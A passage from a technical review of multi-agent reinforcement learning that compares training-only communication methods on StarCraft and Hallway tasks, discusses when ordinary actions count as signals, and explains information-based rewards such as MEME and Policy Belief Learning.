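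The other correction changes the teachers' training target. QMIX trains its values towards the current reward plus the discounted value of the next actions. DDCA takes these next actions from the teacher half the time and from the student otherwise. Suppose an action leads to a choice between two doors, where the teacher would get 1 and the student, who has to guess, would average 0. Without discounting, the usual target is 1, but DDCA's averages 0.5. The teacher will then prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.6, which the student can also obtain.

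This works only for later choices. In the original two-door game, B makes a single decision, so there is no next action to adjust. With DDCA, B would still learn to guess, whereas the adaptive method of Warrington and colleagues would lead it to the safe option.

The table gives average win rates in percent over five runs, with standard deviations. Only POTIE keeps its channel during testing.

| Task | QMIX | CADP | DDCA | POTIE |
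|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56.2 ± 20.3 | 79.0 ± 11.3 | 90.5 ± 9.2 | 85.6 ± 5.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.1 ± 26.8 | 57.6 ± 7.5 | 63.2 ± 32.4 | 84.8 ± 3.2 |
| zerg_10_vs_11 (SMACv2) | 24.5 ± 4.9 | 14.9 ± 3.3 | 27.9 ± 3.7 | 34.8 ± 4.8 |
| Hallway | 9.7 ± 4.6 | 12.4 ± 9.0 | 80.4 ± 22.5 | 96.1 ± 8.6 |

DDCA did best among the methods without messages, though its lead on 6h_vs_8z was much smaller than the variation between runs. On that map, students that simply copied the teacher did better than students trained with DDCA, apparently because of the adjusted targets. On easier maps, plain copying was usually enough to match the communicating team.

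The two research groups got different results for CADP with QPLEX. Zhou and colleagues found that CADP improved QPLEX on all three of their maps, by as much as 88 percentage points. Wojtala and colleagues tested it on easier maps, where it usually did no better than QPLEX alone. They started pruning at step 0, because that worked best on two SMACv2 maps, while Zhou and colleagues waited until late in training. Battle lengths also differed, so each result could be right for its own conditions.

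### Does Hallway need communication?

Training-only communication has its clearest success on the Hallway task. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task along with NDQ, a method for sending fewer messages. Each agent starts at a random position in its own corridor and sees only its own position. All the corridors lead to the same goal, and the team wins only if every agent enters it at the same moment. If one arrives early, the episode ends without a reward.

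Wojtala and colleagues tested Hallway with three corridors, of lengths 2, 6 and 10. They tried 13 standard methods without messages, including QMIX, QPLEX and MAPPO, and none solved the task. DDCA won 80.4% of episodes on average. The researchers know of no earlier method that solved Hallway without messages at test time. The result depends on tuning, since many other settings of the schedule solved the task in only three or four of five runs.

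Researchers often treat Hallway as a task that needs communication. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023), which presents a communication method called MASIA, attributes QMIX's failure there to a need for frequent messages. But the rules suggest that the agents could succeed by counting. Suppose they all aim to enter the goal on step 10. An agent that starts $d$ steps away waits for $10 - d$ steps and then walks straight there:

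| Corridor length | Starting distance | Steps spent waiting | Steps spent walking | Arrival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | step 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | step 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | step 10 |

Every agent knows its position and can count its own past steps, so this rule uses only local history. Agents that follow it win every episode, wherever they start, and finish within Wang and colleagues' time limit, which is the length of the longest corridor plus ten steps.

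The rule requires agents to be able to wait. Wang and colleagues include standing still among the actions, as does *M2I2* (2025), which uses a version with four corridors. Wojtala and colleagues mention only moves to the left and right, but their version almost certainly allows waiting too, because MASIA won every test episode in their experiments. Without waiting, an agent at an odd distance could never arrive together with one at an even distance, so with random starts in these corridors, even a communicating team could win at most a quarter of the time.

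If this reasoning is right, the channel gave the agents no information that they needed at execution, but helped them find a policy that was available from the start. This is an inference from the rules, and Wojtala and colleagues did not test it. They could check it by recording whether their trained students always arrive on the same step.

It would also explain why ordinary methods fail. Counting works only if all three agents use the same arrival time, and an agent that adopts a good time gains nothing until the others adopt it too. Wang and colleagues' agents found an easier solution using messages. Each agent walks to the square next to the goal, signals that it is ready and waits for the others, and then they all step in together.

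A student can't copy that solution. With three corridors, the last agent might be ready almost immediately or only after nine steps, depending on where it started, and an agent waiting in the short corridor has no information about which. To help its students, the teacher has to switch to a fixed arrival time, which DDCA's corrections encourage. Consistent with this, the students did not solve Hallway without the corrections.

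The MASIA paper reports similar evidence from agents trained on recordings of expert play in corridors of lengths 4, 6 and 10. Agents with MASIA's messages won 100% of episodes, and agents using the same learning algorithm without messages won 0.25%. The experts had probably timed their last step by listening to one another.

Some tasks do depend on information that only a message can provide. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, three sensors are in a row, and two neighbouring sensors must scan an area together to find a target. Each scan reduces the reward by 5. A target worth 20 is always present between sensors 1 and 2, and one worth 30 appears between sensors 2 and 3 half the time. Sensor 1 should switch off when the second target appears, but it can't see that target.

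With a message from sensor 3, the team earns 20 when the second target is present and 10 when it is absent, an average of 15. Without one, sensor 1 does best by scanning every time. The team then wastes 5 whenever the second target appears and averages 12.5, which is what QMIX earned. A training-only channel could not raise this average, because sensor 1's history does not help it predict the next target.

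The StarCraft map 1o2r_vs_4r is a less extreme case. A flying scout, the Overseer, starts next to the enemy, while its two allies start at another random place and don't know where to go. Without messages, the allies can still search the map, but they lose time.

### Why some designers keep the channel open

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*, Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) object to what they call "silent" execution. They argue that agents trained with global information and then cut off from it face a mismatch between training and use. This could make them fragile if their view is limited or if the team's communication network changes in ways that training did not cover.

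Their alternative, DG-MAPPO, uses the same channel in training and execution and has no central critic. Each agent sends a vector of features to its neighbours, which combine it with their own and pass the result on. After $K$ rounds, information can travel across $K$ links. If agent $i$ has $|N_i|$ neighbours and each vector contains $|h|$ numbers, every step requires the team to send

$$K \sum_i |N_i|\,|h|$$

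numbers. Training also requires neighbours to exchange and average some of their network parameters.

On nine of ten SMAC maps, DG-MAPPO matched or beat three methods whose agents don't communicate during execution. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z it won 91.9% of battles, against 85.3% for the best of the others, though with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Shaik and colleagues took the competing SMAC figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. When they reduced the communication range from 9 to 4 units, the agents still won 77% of battles on 6h_vs_8z with one round of messages and 84% with six.

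These results show that agents can learn well without central information, but they don't directly support the objection. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how silent agents cope with a changed network, and they did not compare DG-MAPPO with TACO, CADP or DDCA, which prepare agents for the loss of the channel. The objection also applies less to methods such as MAPPO, where only the critic uses the global state. DG-MAPPO's own theory assumes that a chain of working links connects every pair of agents.

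Keeping the channel open does not guarantee good results either. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) warns that poor messages can overload the learning networks and reduce performance. In Wojtala and colleagues' experiments, the communication method MASIA won no battles on 6h_vs_8z, while QMIX without messages won 18%. Another communication method, MAIC, won no episodes of Hallway.

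Other methods keep some communication at deployment. Wang and colleagues dropped 80% of NDQ's messages in StarCraft with little effect, but its win rates fell sharply when they dropped them all. POTIE still performed well when up to 60% of the connections between agents failed. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) removes the teacher's global view but keeps the messages. Its agents learn to approximate that view from their own observations and their neighbours' messages.

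## When an action counts as a signal, and what it costs

Agents with no communication channel may still learn from their partners' actions, as B can from A's steps in the two-door game. Researchers disagree about when such actions count as communication. Making its steps informative may also require A to give up time or reward.

### Intention, position and adaptation

Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, distinguished explicit from implicit communication by the sender's intention. In explicit communication, the sender deliberately shares specific information, as when a robot nods in answer to a question. Communication is implicit when behaviour reveals information that the sender does not deliberately convey, as when a robot's gaze reveals what it is attending to.

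In one experiment, people taught a humanoid robot the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. Nine people worked with a robot that looked where they pointed and shrugged when it was confused, and they took 101 seconds on average. Another nine worked with a robot that mostly looked straight ahead and nodded or shook its head only when asked, and they took 175 seconds on average. People noticed errors sooner when they could see that the robot had not looked at the button they were pointing to. The shrug probably helped too, so gaze may not explain the whole difference.

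The robot's programmers had decided that its gaze should follow its attention, so it is unclear whose intention should count. The problem is worse with learned agents, because training makes an action more likely if it led to reward, whether it helped directly or because a partner understood it, and doesn't mark any action as meant to inform. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) point out that a definition based on intention requires researchers to attribute human-like mental states to artificial agents.

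*Evolution of implicit and explicit communication in a group of mobile robots* (De Greef and Nolfi, 2010) defines an implicit signal as one that an agent's physical position generates and other agents detect. The definition is easy to apply, but it covers almost anything an agent does in view of others.

Biologists distinguish signals from cues by what each behaviour is adapted to do. *The evolution of communication* (Scott-Phillips) defines an action as a *signal* if it is designed to cause a reaction and the reaction is designed to respond to it. If only the reaction is designed for this, the action is a *cue*. For example, mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide people breathe out, but people don't breathe out to attract mosquitoes. If only the action is designed for this, it is *coercion*. Scott-Phillips argues that an action and a matching reaction are unlikely to appear together,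 so communication should develop out of cues or coercion.

This distinction suits learned agents best, with training in place of natural selection. Suppose A walks to the right door for reasons unrelated to B, and B learns to follow. A's walk is a cue. If A later learns to set off earlier because B's response earns more reward, the early start is a signal. An experimenter could check this by retraining A with a partner that can't see A. If A no longer sets off early, the early start depended on B's response. In machine learning, "implicit signal" usually covers both cues and signals in the biologist's sense.

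### Testing for signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed two tests that need no assumptions about intention. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Its partner shows *positive listening* if changing the message changes the partner's behaviour.

Both tests can be adapted to ordinary actions. Let $x$ be something that only A knows and $z$ whatever both agents know. A's action $a_A$ shows positive signalling if

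$$I(a_A; x \mid z) > 0.$$

B shows positive listening if, for some history $h$ and some alternative action $a_A'$,

$$\pi_B(\cdot \mid h, a_A) \ne \pi_B(\cdot \mid h, a_A').$$

Only A's action changes here, and everything else that B has observed stays the same.

Either property can hold without the other. The table shows this for the two-door game, assuming that B sees A's steps and that the steps carry no penalty.

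| A steps towards | B's response | Positive signalling | Positive listening | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| the right door | always takes the safe option | yes | no | 0.5 |
| a door chosen by coin toss | opens the door A approached | no | yes | 0 |
| the right door | opens the door A approached | yes | yes | 1 |
| the right door | opens the other door | yes | yes | −1 |

In the last row, the agents pass both tests but get the worst possible result because they attach opposite meanings to the same step. The tests can therefore detect communication that isn't useful.

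Positive signalling is especially weak evidence of communication when the signals are ordinary actions, because any agent that uses private information for its own task will meet the criterion, even if no other agent is observing.

Lowe and colleagues found that signalling without listening can arise by accident even on an explicit channel. In each round, two agents saw a table of random payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. In games with two actions per agent, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.20 nats, which made the agents appear to be announcing their plans. It was still 0.20 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery throughout training.

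This happened because the same layers of the network produced both the action and the message. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to reflect that sorting. With separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.03. The partner had little reason to use the message in any case, since it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone. In 89% of test games, changing the message had almost no effect on the partner's choice.

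*Instantaneous coordination*, a common measure of listening, can fail to detect it. It is the mutual information between one agent's message or action and the other agent's next action, pooled over many situations. Suppose A always announces its action truthfully, and B picks the best reply under payoffs that change at random. B relies on every announcement, but the measure is zero because the best reply to a given announcement is equally often action 1 or action 2. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend varying the message within a single situation and recording how B's action probabilities change. They call this measure the *causal influence of communication*.

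Switching off the channel after training is also an imperfect test, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. Training a separate team without a channel avoids this problem, but *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that the channel's extra network capacity can help agents learn. The same uncertainty affects CADP's football results.

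### Four hard cases

A driver edges into a junction. If the driver only wants to see past a parked van, the movement is a cue to the driver's plans. If drivers edge forward because others then give way, it is a signal. The car might also block the lane, so that others brake to avoid a collision without inferring anything. They would still pass the test for positive listening, because the test measures any influence the first driver's actions have on their behaviour, including physical obstruction.

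Footprints are a visible effect of an ordinary action, and a tracker can learn from them where the walker went. A definition based on the walker's current position does not cover them, because the walker may be far away by the time anyone sees the prints. Footprints are usually a cue, but they become a signal if the walker steps in soft ground so that friends can follow. To test for listening, an experimenter would change the footprints and see whether the tracker changes course.

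Suppose a light flashes in half of all episodes, and two agents both run when it flashes and stay put otherwise. Their actions share one bit of mutual information, although neither agent responds to the other. Conditional on the flash, the mutual information is zero. Making one agent run without a flash would not make the other run.

Standing still can be informative if the agent would have moved in other circumstances, so an agent that never moves reveals nothing. If agent A stays put when door 1 is correct and steps sideways when door 2 is correct, staying put identifies door 1. In the game Cleanup, one agent's pauses came to indicate that it had found no apples to pursue.

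### The price of a detour

In the two-door game, suppose A can mark the correct door only by taking a detour that subtracts 0.2 from the team's reward. B then opens the correct door, and the team earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Without the detour, B takes the safe option and the team earns 0.5. Signalling therefore gives the team a higher reward as long as the detour subtracts less than 0.5.

If B sometimes misreads the detour and picks the right door only with probability $q$, the team earns $2q - 1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost. This exceeds 0.5 only if

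$$c < 2q - 1.5.$$

At 90% accuracy, A can afford a detour costing up to 0.3.

A can also reduce the cost by staying put to signal door 1 and making the detour only for door 2, which incurs the cost in half of all episodes. If the signal is always read correctly, the team earns $1 - c/2$ on average, so signalling is worthwhile up to a cost of 1.

More doors require more information. If B can distinguish $k$ different actions, one step can convey at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and $T$ steps at most $T\log_2 k$. An agent with five distinguishable actions (staying put or moving in one of four directions) can send up to 2.32 bits per step. Identifying one of eight equally likely doors takes 3 bits, so this agent needs two steps. A reaches the maximum rate only by using all its distinguishable actions equally often, including those that harm its own task.

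### Markov coding games

Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, study this trade-off in what they call a *Markov coding game*. A sender receives a random message $M$ and then carries out an unrelated task. The receiver sees everything the sender did and guesses the message. Both agents receive

$$R(Z) + \zeta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat M = M],$$

where $R(Z)$ is the sender's return from the task, $\hat M$ is the guess, and $\zeta$ is the reward for a correct guess.

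In their simplest example, the sender has two equally likely messages and three possible actions, worth 4, 3 and 0. If it always takes the best action, the receiver can only guess, and the pair earns $4 + \zeta/2$ on average. If it takes the action worth 4 for one message and the action worth 3 for the other, the receiver is always right and the pair earns $3.5 + \zeta$ on average. Signalling therefore earns more when $\zeta$ exceeds 1. At $\zeta = 10$, the pair earns 13.5 with signalling and 9 without it.

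Agents that learn independently may never find the better solution. If the sender first settles on the action worth 4, its actions carry no information for the receiver to learn from. The receiver therefore ignores them, and the sender has no reason to vary them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. One way to avoid it, used in Policy Belief Learning, is to add a reward for actions that inform the partner.

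Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, has two stages:

1. It trains an ordinary policy for the task, with a bonus for randomness. The objective is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha H(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes the policy more random.
2. It uses the message in place of chance to select among the policy's actions, without changing how often each action occurs on average.

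Suppose the policy goes left or right with equal probability, and four messages are equally likely. The sender goes left for messages 1 and 2 and right for messages 3 and 4. This step conveys one bit, and another such choice can identify which of the remaining two messages is meant. If the policy instead goes left 75% of the time, the sender goes left for three of the messages and right for one, which conveys 0.81 bits on average. The receiver knows the policy and the matching procedure, so it can update the probability of each message after every step and guess the most likely one at the end.

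Averaged over messages, the sender receives exactly the reward that the random policy would have received. Communication therefore reduces reward only through the first stage, where the bonus can make the policy choose worse actions more often. If several actions are equally good, the sender can communicate without losing any reward.

A test on a 4 × 4 grid shows how spare steps help a sender communicate. The sender has eight steps to reach the opposite corner, which takes at least six moves, and arriving early brings no extra reward. There are only 20 shortest routes, so the sender has to use the spare steps to convey more than 20 messages without error. MEME remained optimal or nearly optimal with 128 messages. A standard reinforcement learner, paired with a receiver that always made the best possible guess, succeeded only slightly more than half the time.

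MEME also transmitted black-and-white images through two control tasks, sending 256 pixels by balancing a pole on a cart and 484 pixels by playing the video game Pong. It reproduced every pixel while achieving the maximum return or very close to it. When the environment replaced 5% of actions with random ones, the image sent through the pole task was barely worse. The Pong image was still perfect, but the sender won only about 80% of games.

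These results depend on the receiver seeing the whole episode, knowing the sender's policy in advance and acting only at the end. In many team tasks, a partner has to respond after a few steps and may see only some of those steps. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) relaxes a different assumption by limiting how much information about the message reaches the sender.

MEME's signals are also hard for outsiders to detect, because an observer who doesn't know the message sees each course of action as often as under the ordinary policy. Sokota and colleagues suggest using this property for covert communication. For the same reason, a researcher needs access to the sender's private information to test for positive signalling.

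### Signals in a control system

Communication is never free when a task has a single best action at every moment. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, calculated its price for a standard engineering model. In the one-dimensional case, a controller tries to keep a state $x_t$ close to zero, for example a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The state changes according to

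$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's input and $w_t$ is a random disturbance with variance $\psi$. The cost per step is $F x_t^2 + G u_t^2$, so both deviation and effort are expensive. The best policy is $u_t = -K x_t$ for some constant $K$, and its average cost is $J^*$.

To communicate, the controller adds a small random-looking signal $s_t$ that encodes the message, so that $u_t = -K x_t + s_t$. A receiver that knows the system and sees the state can subtract the expected movement:

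$$x_{t+1} - (a - bK)x_t = b s_t + w_t.$$

This leaves the signal plus the disturbance, as in an ordinary noisy radio channel. If the controller may raise the average cost by at most $V$, the highest reliable rate in bits per step is

$$C(V) = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{V}{J^* + G\psi/b^2}\right).$$

If effort is free ($G = 0$), the rate depends only on the percentage increase in cost:

| Increase in control cost | Bits per step |
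|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 300% | 1 |
| 1,500% | 2 |

The first fractions of a bit per step add far less to the cost than later ones. At a 10% higher cost, sending one bit takes about 15 steps, while sending one bit at every step quadruples the cost. These limits assume long messages and good codes, and a learned policy could do much worse.

Chen and Gunduz proved that this way of choosing inputs is optimal. An engineer can therefore design the controller first and then add the best possible signal. This *separation principle* fails when the controller and the receiver get only noisy observations of the state. For that case, Chen and Gunduz derived an achievable rate that may not be the maximum.

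### Slow pursuers and a fast evader

MEME and the LQG result assume a sender and receiver that already agree on a code. Grupen and colleagues studied whether agents that learn separately come to rely on each other's positions without one. In their game, three pursuers chase an evader across a square whose opposite edges connect, so that nobody can be cornered. Capture earns 50, and every other step costs 0.1. The evader follows a fixed rule, choosing the direction $\theta$ that minimises

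$$\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}\cos(\theta - \theta_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the distance to pursuer $i$ and $\theta_i$ its direction. The evader therefore heads for the largest gap, avoiding nearby pursuers most strongly.

When pursuers are slower than the evader, chasing it in a straight line doesn't work, and untrained agents almost never catch it by luck. Grupen and colleagues used two forms of curriculum to solve this. The pursuers started 20% faster than the evader, and their speed fell in stages to 40% of the evader's. At the beginning, they also learned from the experience of running straight at it. In tests early in training, agents that lacked either form of curriculum failed to learn the task.

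After the full curriculum, the pursuers could catch the evader at half its speed. The researchers compared them with three other teams:

- Greedy pursuers, which ignored each other and ran straight at the evader, stopped being effective once they were no faster than it.
- Pursuers trained with the same curriculum but unable to see each other failed at 80% of its speed and below. Each always approached from its own fixed side.
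- Pincer pursuers, which followed a hand-written rule for encircling the evader, failed at the same point even though the rule exploited knowledge of how the evader moves.

The best evidence that teammates' positions mattered is that the team whose members couldn't see each other failed. Those agents trained without that information from the start, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the failure. Pursuers with full sight also had preferred angles of attack, but they adjusted them during the chase and sometimes moved away from the evader to keep the formation intact.

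Grupen and colleagues measured signalling by instantaneous coordination, here the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step. The fully trained team reached 0.375 bits per step, and no other team exceeded 0.15. The figure rose as the pursuers became slower and the task harder. The share of steps with above-average influence also rose to nearly 30%, compared with 10–15% in most other cases.

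These figures do not show whether pursuers are listening to each other or reacting to a shared event. Greedy pursuers ignore each other by design, yet their score rose slightly at low speeds. They happened to form a triangle around the evader, which zigzagged between them while they all followed its movements. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". The trained team also reacts to the evader, so some of its 0.375 bits may arise in the same way.

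It is also unclear what the pursuers' positions could have signalled, because every pursuer in the trained team sees the evader and all its teammates and so has no private observation to reveal. The positions count as implicit signals under De Greef and Nolfi's definition, but they don't show positive signalling about private information. The experiment is better evidence that agents can learn to coordinate by watching each other than that they can transmit private information.

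A more direct test would be to move one pursuer in the simulator, keep everything else fixed and record whether its teammates change direction. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) later used a similar intervention on agents that estimate facts such as a teammate's orientation and base their actions on those estimates. It overwrote the estimates and measured how much performance fell, which distinguished agents that coordinated from agents that acted independently.

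## Rewards for making one's actions informative

Agents that learn only from the team's reward can get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, so researchers have also tried rewarding agents directly for being informative.

### Why the team's reward may not teach signalling

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic signalling game in 1969, as *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) recounts. A sender sees the state of the world and picks a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Both then get a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The signals mean nothing at first, so the agents have to develop a *convention*, a shared and often arbitrary rule for what each signal means.

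Simple reinforcement can produce a signalling convention. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates this with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act drawn. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time.

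The two-door game shows when this works. Suppose first that B has no safe option. A steps towards the right door with probability $(1+s)/2$, and B opens the door that A approached with probability $(1+l)/2$. The average reward is then

$$s \cdot l.$$

If both agents behave randomly, $s = l = 0$, and changing either number alone leaves the reward at 0. But if $s$ drifts up to 0.1 by chance, B earns more by increasing $l$, and A then earns more by increasing $s$ further.

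With the safe option, the deadlock is stable. B should ignore A's steps unless they are right more than 75% of the time, and while B ignores them, A gets no extra reward for making them more accurate. A small accidental correlation is therefore no longer enough to start the agents signalling.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a general difficulty. If the best policy without communication is unique and deterministic, the listener should ignore messages that are close to random. Designers often reward randomness to encourage exploration, which makes the problem worse by pushing the speaker towards random messages. Their agents often failed to use the communication channel at all, but those that started using it found at least a locally optimal solution.

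Exploration also makes good signals harder to read. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents need random policies to explore but consistent ones to communicate. Suppose A has learned to approach the correct door, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a door at random. A then approaches the correct door with probability $1 - \varepsilon/2$. If A explores more than half the time, B should still take the safe option, even though A's underlying policy is perfectly informative.

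Whether agents get stuck depends on the payoffs. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses a sender that learns from rewards and a receiver that always responds optimally to the sender's current policy. The state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the receiver chooses a number $y$, and both lose $(y-x)^2$. The paper proves that any policy the sender's learning settles on is informative, even if the sender starts with a completely uninformative one. In the baseline case, such policies achieve at least 98% of the possible gain from communication. One likely reason the sender doesn't get stuck is that this receiver can use a weak signal by shifting its estimate slightly, whereas B has to choose a single door.

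Eccles and colleagues' remedy was to train each agent to use the channel before its partner does. For the speaker, they minimise

$$-\lambda H(\bar\pi) + \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the speaker's average distribution over messages, $x$ is its history, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term favours using all messages equally often, and the second keeps the randomness within each situation near a target. They set the target at about half the maximum, because simply maximising the mutual information between message and history led to poor solutions. For the listener, they reward a difference between its action probabilities with and without the messages.

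These additions improved performance in a task where two agents add handwritten digits and in a search for treasure on a grid. But Eccles and colleagues warn that most policies that do well on these two measures earn little reward, since a speaker can be informative about things that don't matter. They intended the measures only to get communication started.

### Revealing or hiding a goal

Ordinary actions can earn a similar bonus. In Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, agent A knows the goal of the episode and agent B has to infer it by watching A. A trains alone to maximise

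$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S),$$

where $r$ is its reward from the task and $I(A;G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between its action and the goal, given its current state. A positive $\beta$ trains A to reveal the goal, and a negative $\beta$ trains it to hide the goal.

To estimate the information, the algorithm compares A's policy for the current goal, $\pi_g$, with its average policy over all goals, $\pi_0$:

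$$I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_g(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s))\big], \qquad \pi_0(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g)\,\pi_g(a \mid s).$$

Suppose there are two equally likely goals. If A goes left 90% of the time for one goal and right 90% of the time for the other, $\pi_0$ is an even split and the divergence is 0.53 bits. If A goes up whichever goal it has, the divergence is zero. The algorithm runs episodes with random goals, calculates the divergence at each state that A visits, and averages the results.

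Training adjusts A's action probabilities in the current state to raise or lower the divergence. It also adds $\beta$ times the divergence to A's reward, so that A learns to reach states where it can reveal or hide more later.

With continuous actions, the average policy may be hard to calculate. Strouse and colleagues suggest replacing it with a bell-shaped approximation, which gives a *variational bound*, in this case an estimate that can be too high but never too low. Overestimating the information is a bigger risk for an agent that tries to reveal its goal, because it could earn a bonus for information that its actions don't contain.

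B may see where A is but not A's actions, such as the forces it applies to a robot's joints. For this case, the researchers used the mutual information between A's state and the goal, which they estimated by counting how often A visited each state under each goal.

They tested both versions on a 5 × 5 grid with one possible goal in the top left corner and another in the top right. Reaching the correct corner earned 1 and reaching the other earned −1. With $\beta = 0.025$, A's first step was usually sideways, which revealed the goal. With $\beta = -0.025$, A went up as far as it could before turning. Neither behaviour made A's route longer, because a shortest path can take its upward and sideways moves in any order.

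The researchers then fixed A's policy and trained B to reach the goal by watching A. When A hid the goal, B took about 30% longer to reach it than when A revealed it, and A got there first more often. When A was trained without the bonus, the results fell in between, closer to those with a revealing A. The figures come from the best of ten Bs trained with each A, so they reflect a capable observer rather than a typical one.

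An agent can also benefit from taking a longer path to hide its goal. In another game, each agent needed a key to open the correct door. A could take a key that fitted only that door, or a master key that was further away but did not reveal its goal. B had a shorter path to the doors, so it could win if it learned the goal early. Without a bonus, or with a bonus for revealing its goal, A always took the shortest path, and B beat or tied it in nearly every episode. With a bonus for hiding its goal, A learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. When B trained with an A that had learned this, B beat or tied it much less than half the time.

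This approach avoids the deadlock on the sender's side. A learns to be informative before B exists, and B then learns from a sender that no longer changes. However, the bonus measures only what an ideal observer could learn from A, which B may be unable to work out.

### Rewarding a more accurate belief

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, based the reward on what the partner infers. Their method, Policy Belief Learning (PBL), trains two networks. A *belief module* estimates the partner's private information from the public history, including the partner's actions. A policy then uses this estimate, the agent's own private information and public information to choose actions.

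Let $x$ be A's private information and $b_t$ B's belief about it at step $t$. After A acts, A receives the communication reward

$$r_c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, b^*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x \,\|\, b_{t+1}),$$

where $b^*$ is the most accurate belief that B has held so far in the episode. Here $x$ stands for a distribution that gives the truth a probability of 1, so each divergence is just $-\log$ of the probability that B assigns to the truth. The total reward is $r_e + \alpha r_c$, where $r_e$ comes from the environment and $\alpha$ is a weight.

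Suppose B gives the right door a probability of 0.5, and A's step raises this to 0.9. The reward is

$$r_c = -\ln 0.5 - (-\ln 0.9) = 0.693 - 0.105 = 0.588 \text{ nats},$$

or 0.85 bits. If A's next action misleads B and the probability drops to 0.7, A receives $0.105 - 0.357 = -0.25$ nats. Restoring the belief to 0.9 then earns nothing, because B has already been that accurate. A therefore can't collect extra reward by confusing B and then correcting it.

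Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The policy first learns to play while ignoring the other agent.
2. The agents play with the current policy, and the belief module learns to predict the private information from the recorded actions.
3. The belief module stays fixed while the policy learns from the combined reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Each side learns while the other stays fixed, so it has a consistent partner to learn from. The sender also earns a reward as soon as the partner's belief improves, even if the partner does not yet act on that belief. The process needs some initial information to build on, which can come from the ordinary behaviour learned in step 1. A's actions may begin as cues to its private information, and the communication reward can then turn them into signals.

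### Information and accuracy

Strouse and colleagues reward A for actions that depend on its goal, while Tian and colleagues reward it for making B's belief more accurate. The table compares the two rewards in the two-door game when A's goal is the right door. In the table, B starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door and then, unless it ignores A, gives a probability of 0.9 to the door that A approaches.

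| A steps towards | B's response | Information bonus ($\beta = 1$) | Average belief reward ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| the right door | believes the step | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |
| the right door | ignores the step | 1 bit | 0 |
| the wrong door | believes the step | 1 bit | −2.32 bits |
| a random door | believes the step | 0 | −0.74 bits |

The information bonus is the same whichever door A approaches, as long as A is consistent, but the belief reward depends on how B currently interprets the step. If A kept approaching the wrong door, B would learn the reversed meaning in PBL's next round of belief training, and the same step would then earn a positive reward.

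The two measures agree when B's belief is exactly right for A's behaviour. If A's steps are right 90% of the time and B gives the approached door a probability of 0.9, the average belief reward is

$$0.9 \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

which is also the mutual information.

Neither reward depends on whether B needs the information. If $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is too high, an agent could sacrifice task performance to reveal irrelevant details. The social influence reward is tied more closely to the partner's behavior, because it rewards an agent for changing the partner's action probabilities, but it does not require the partner's belief to become more accurate.

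### Policy Belief Learning in a card game and in bridge

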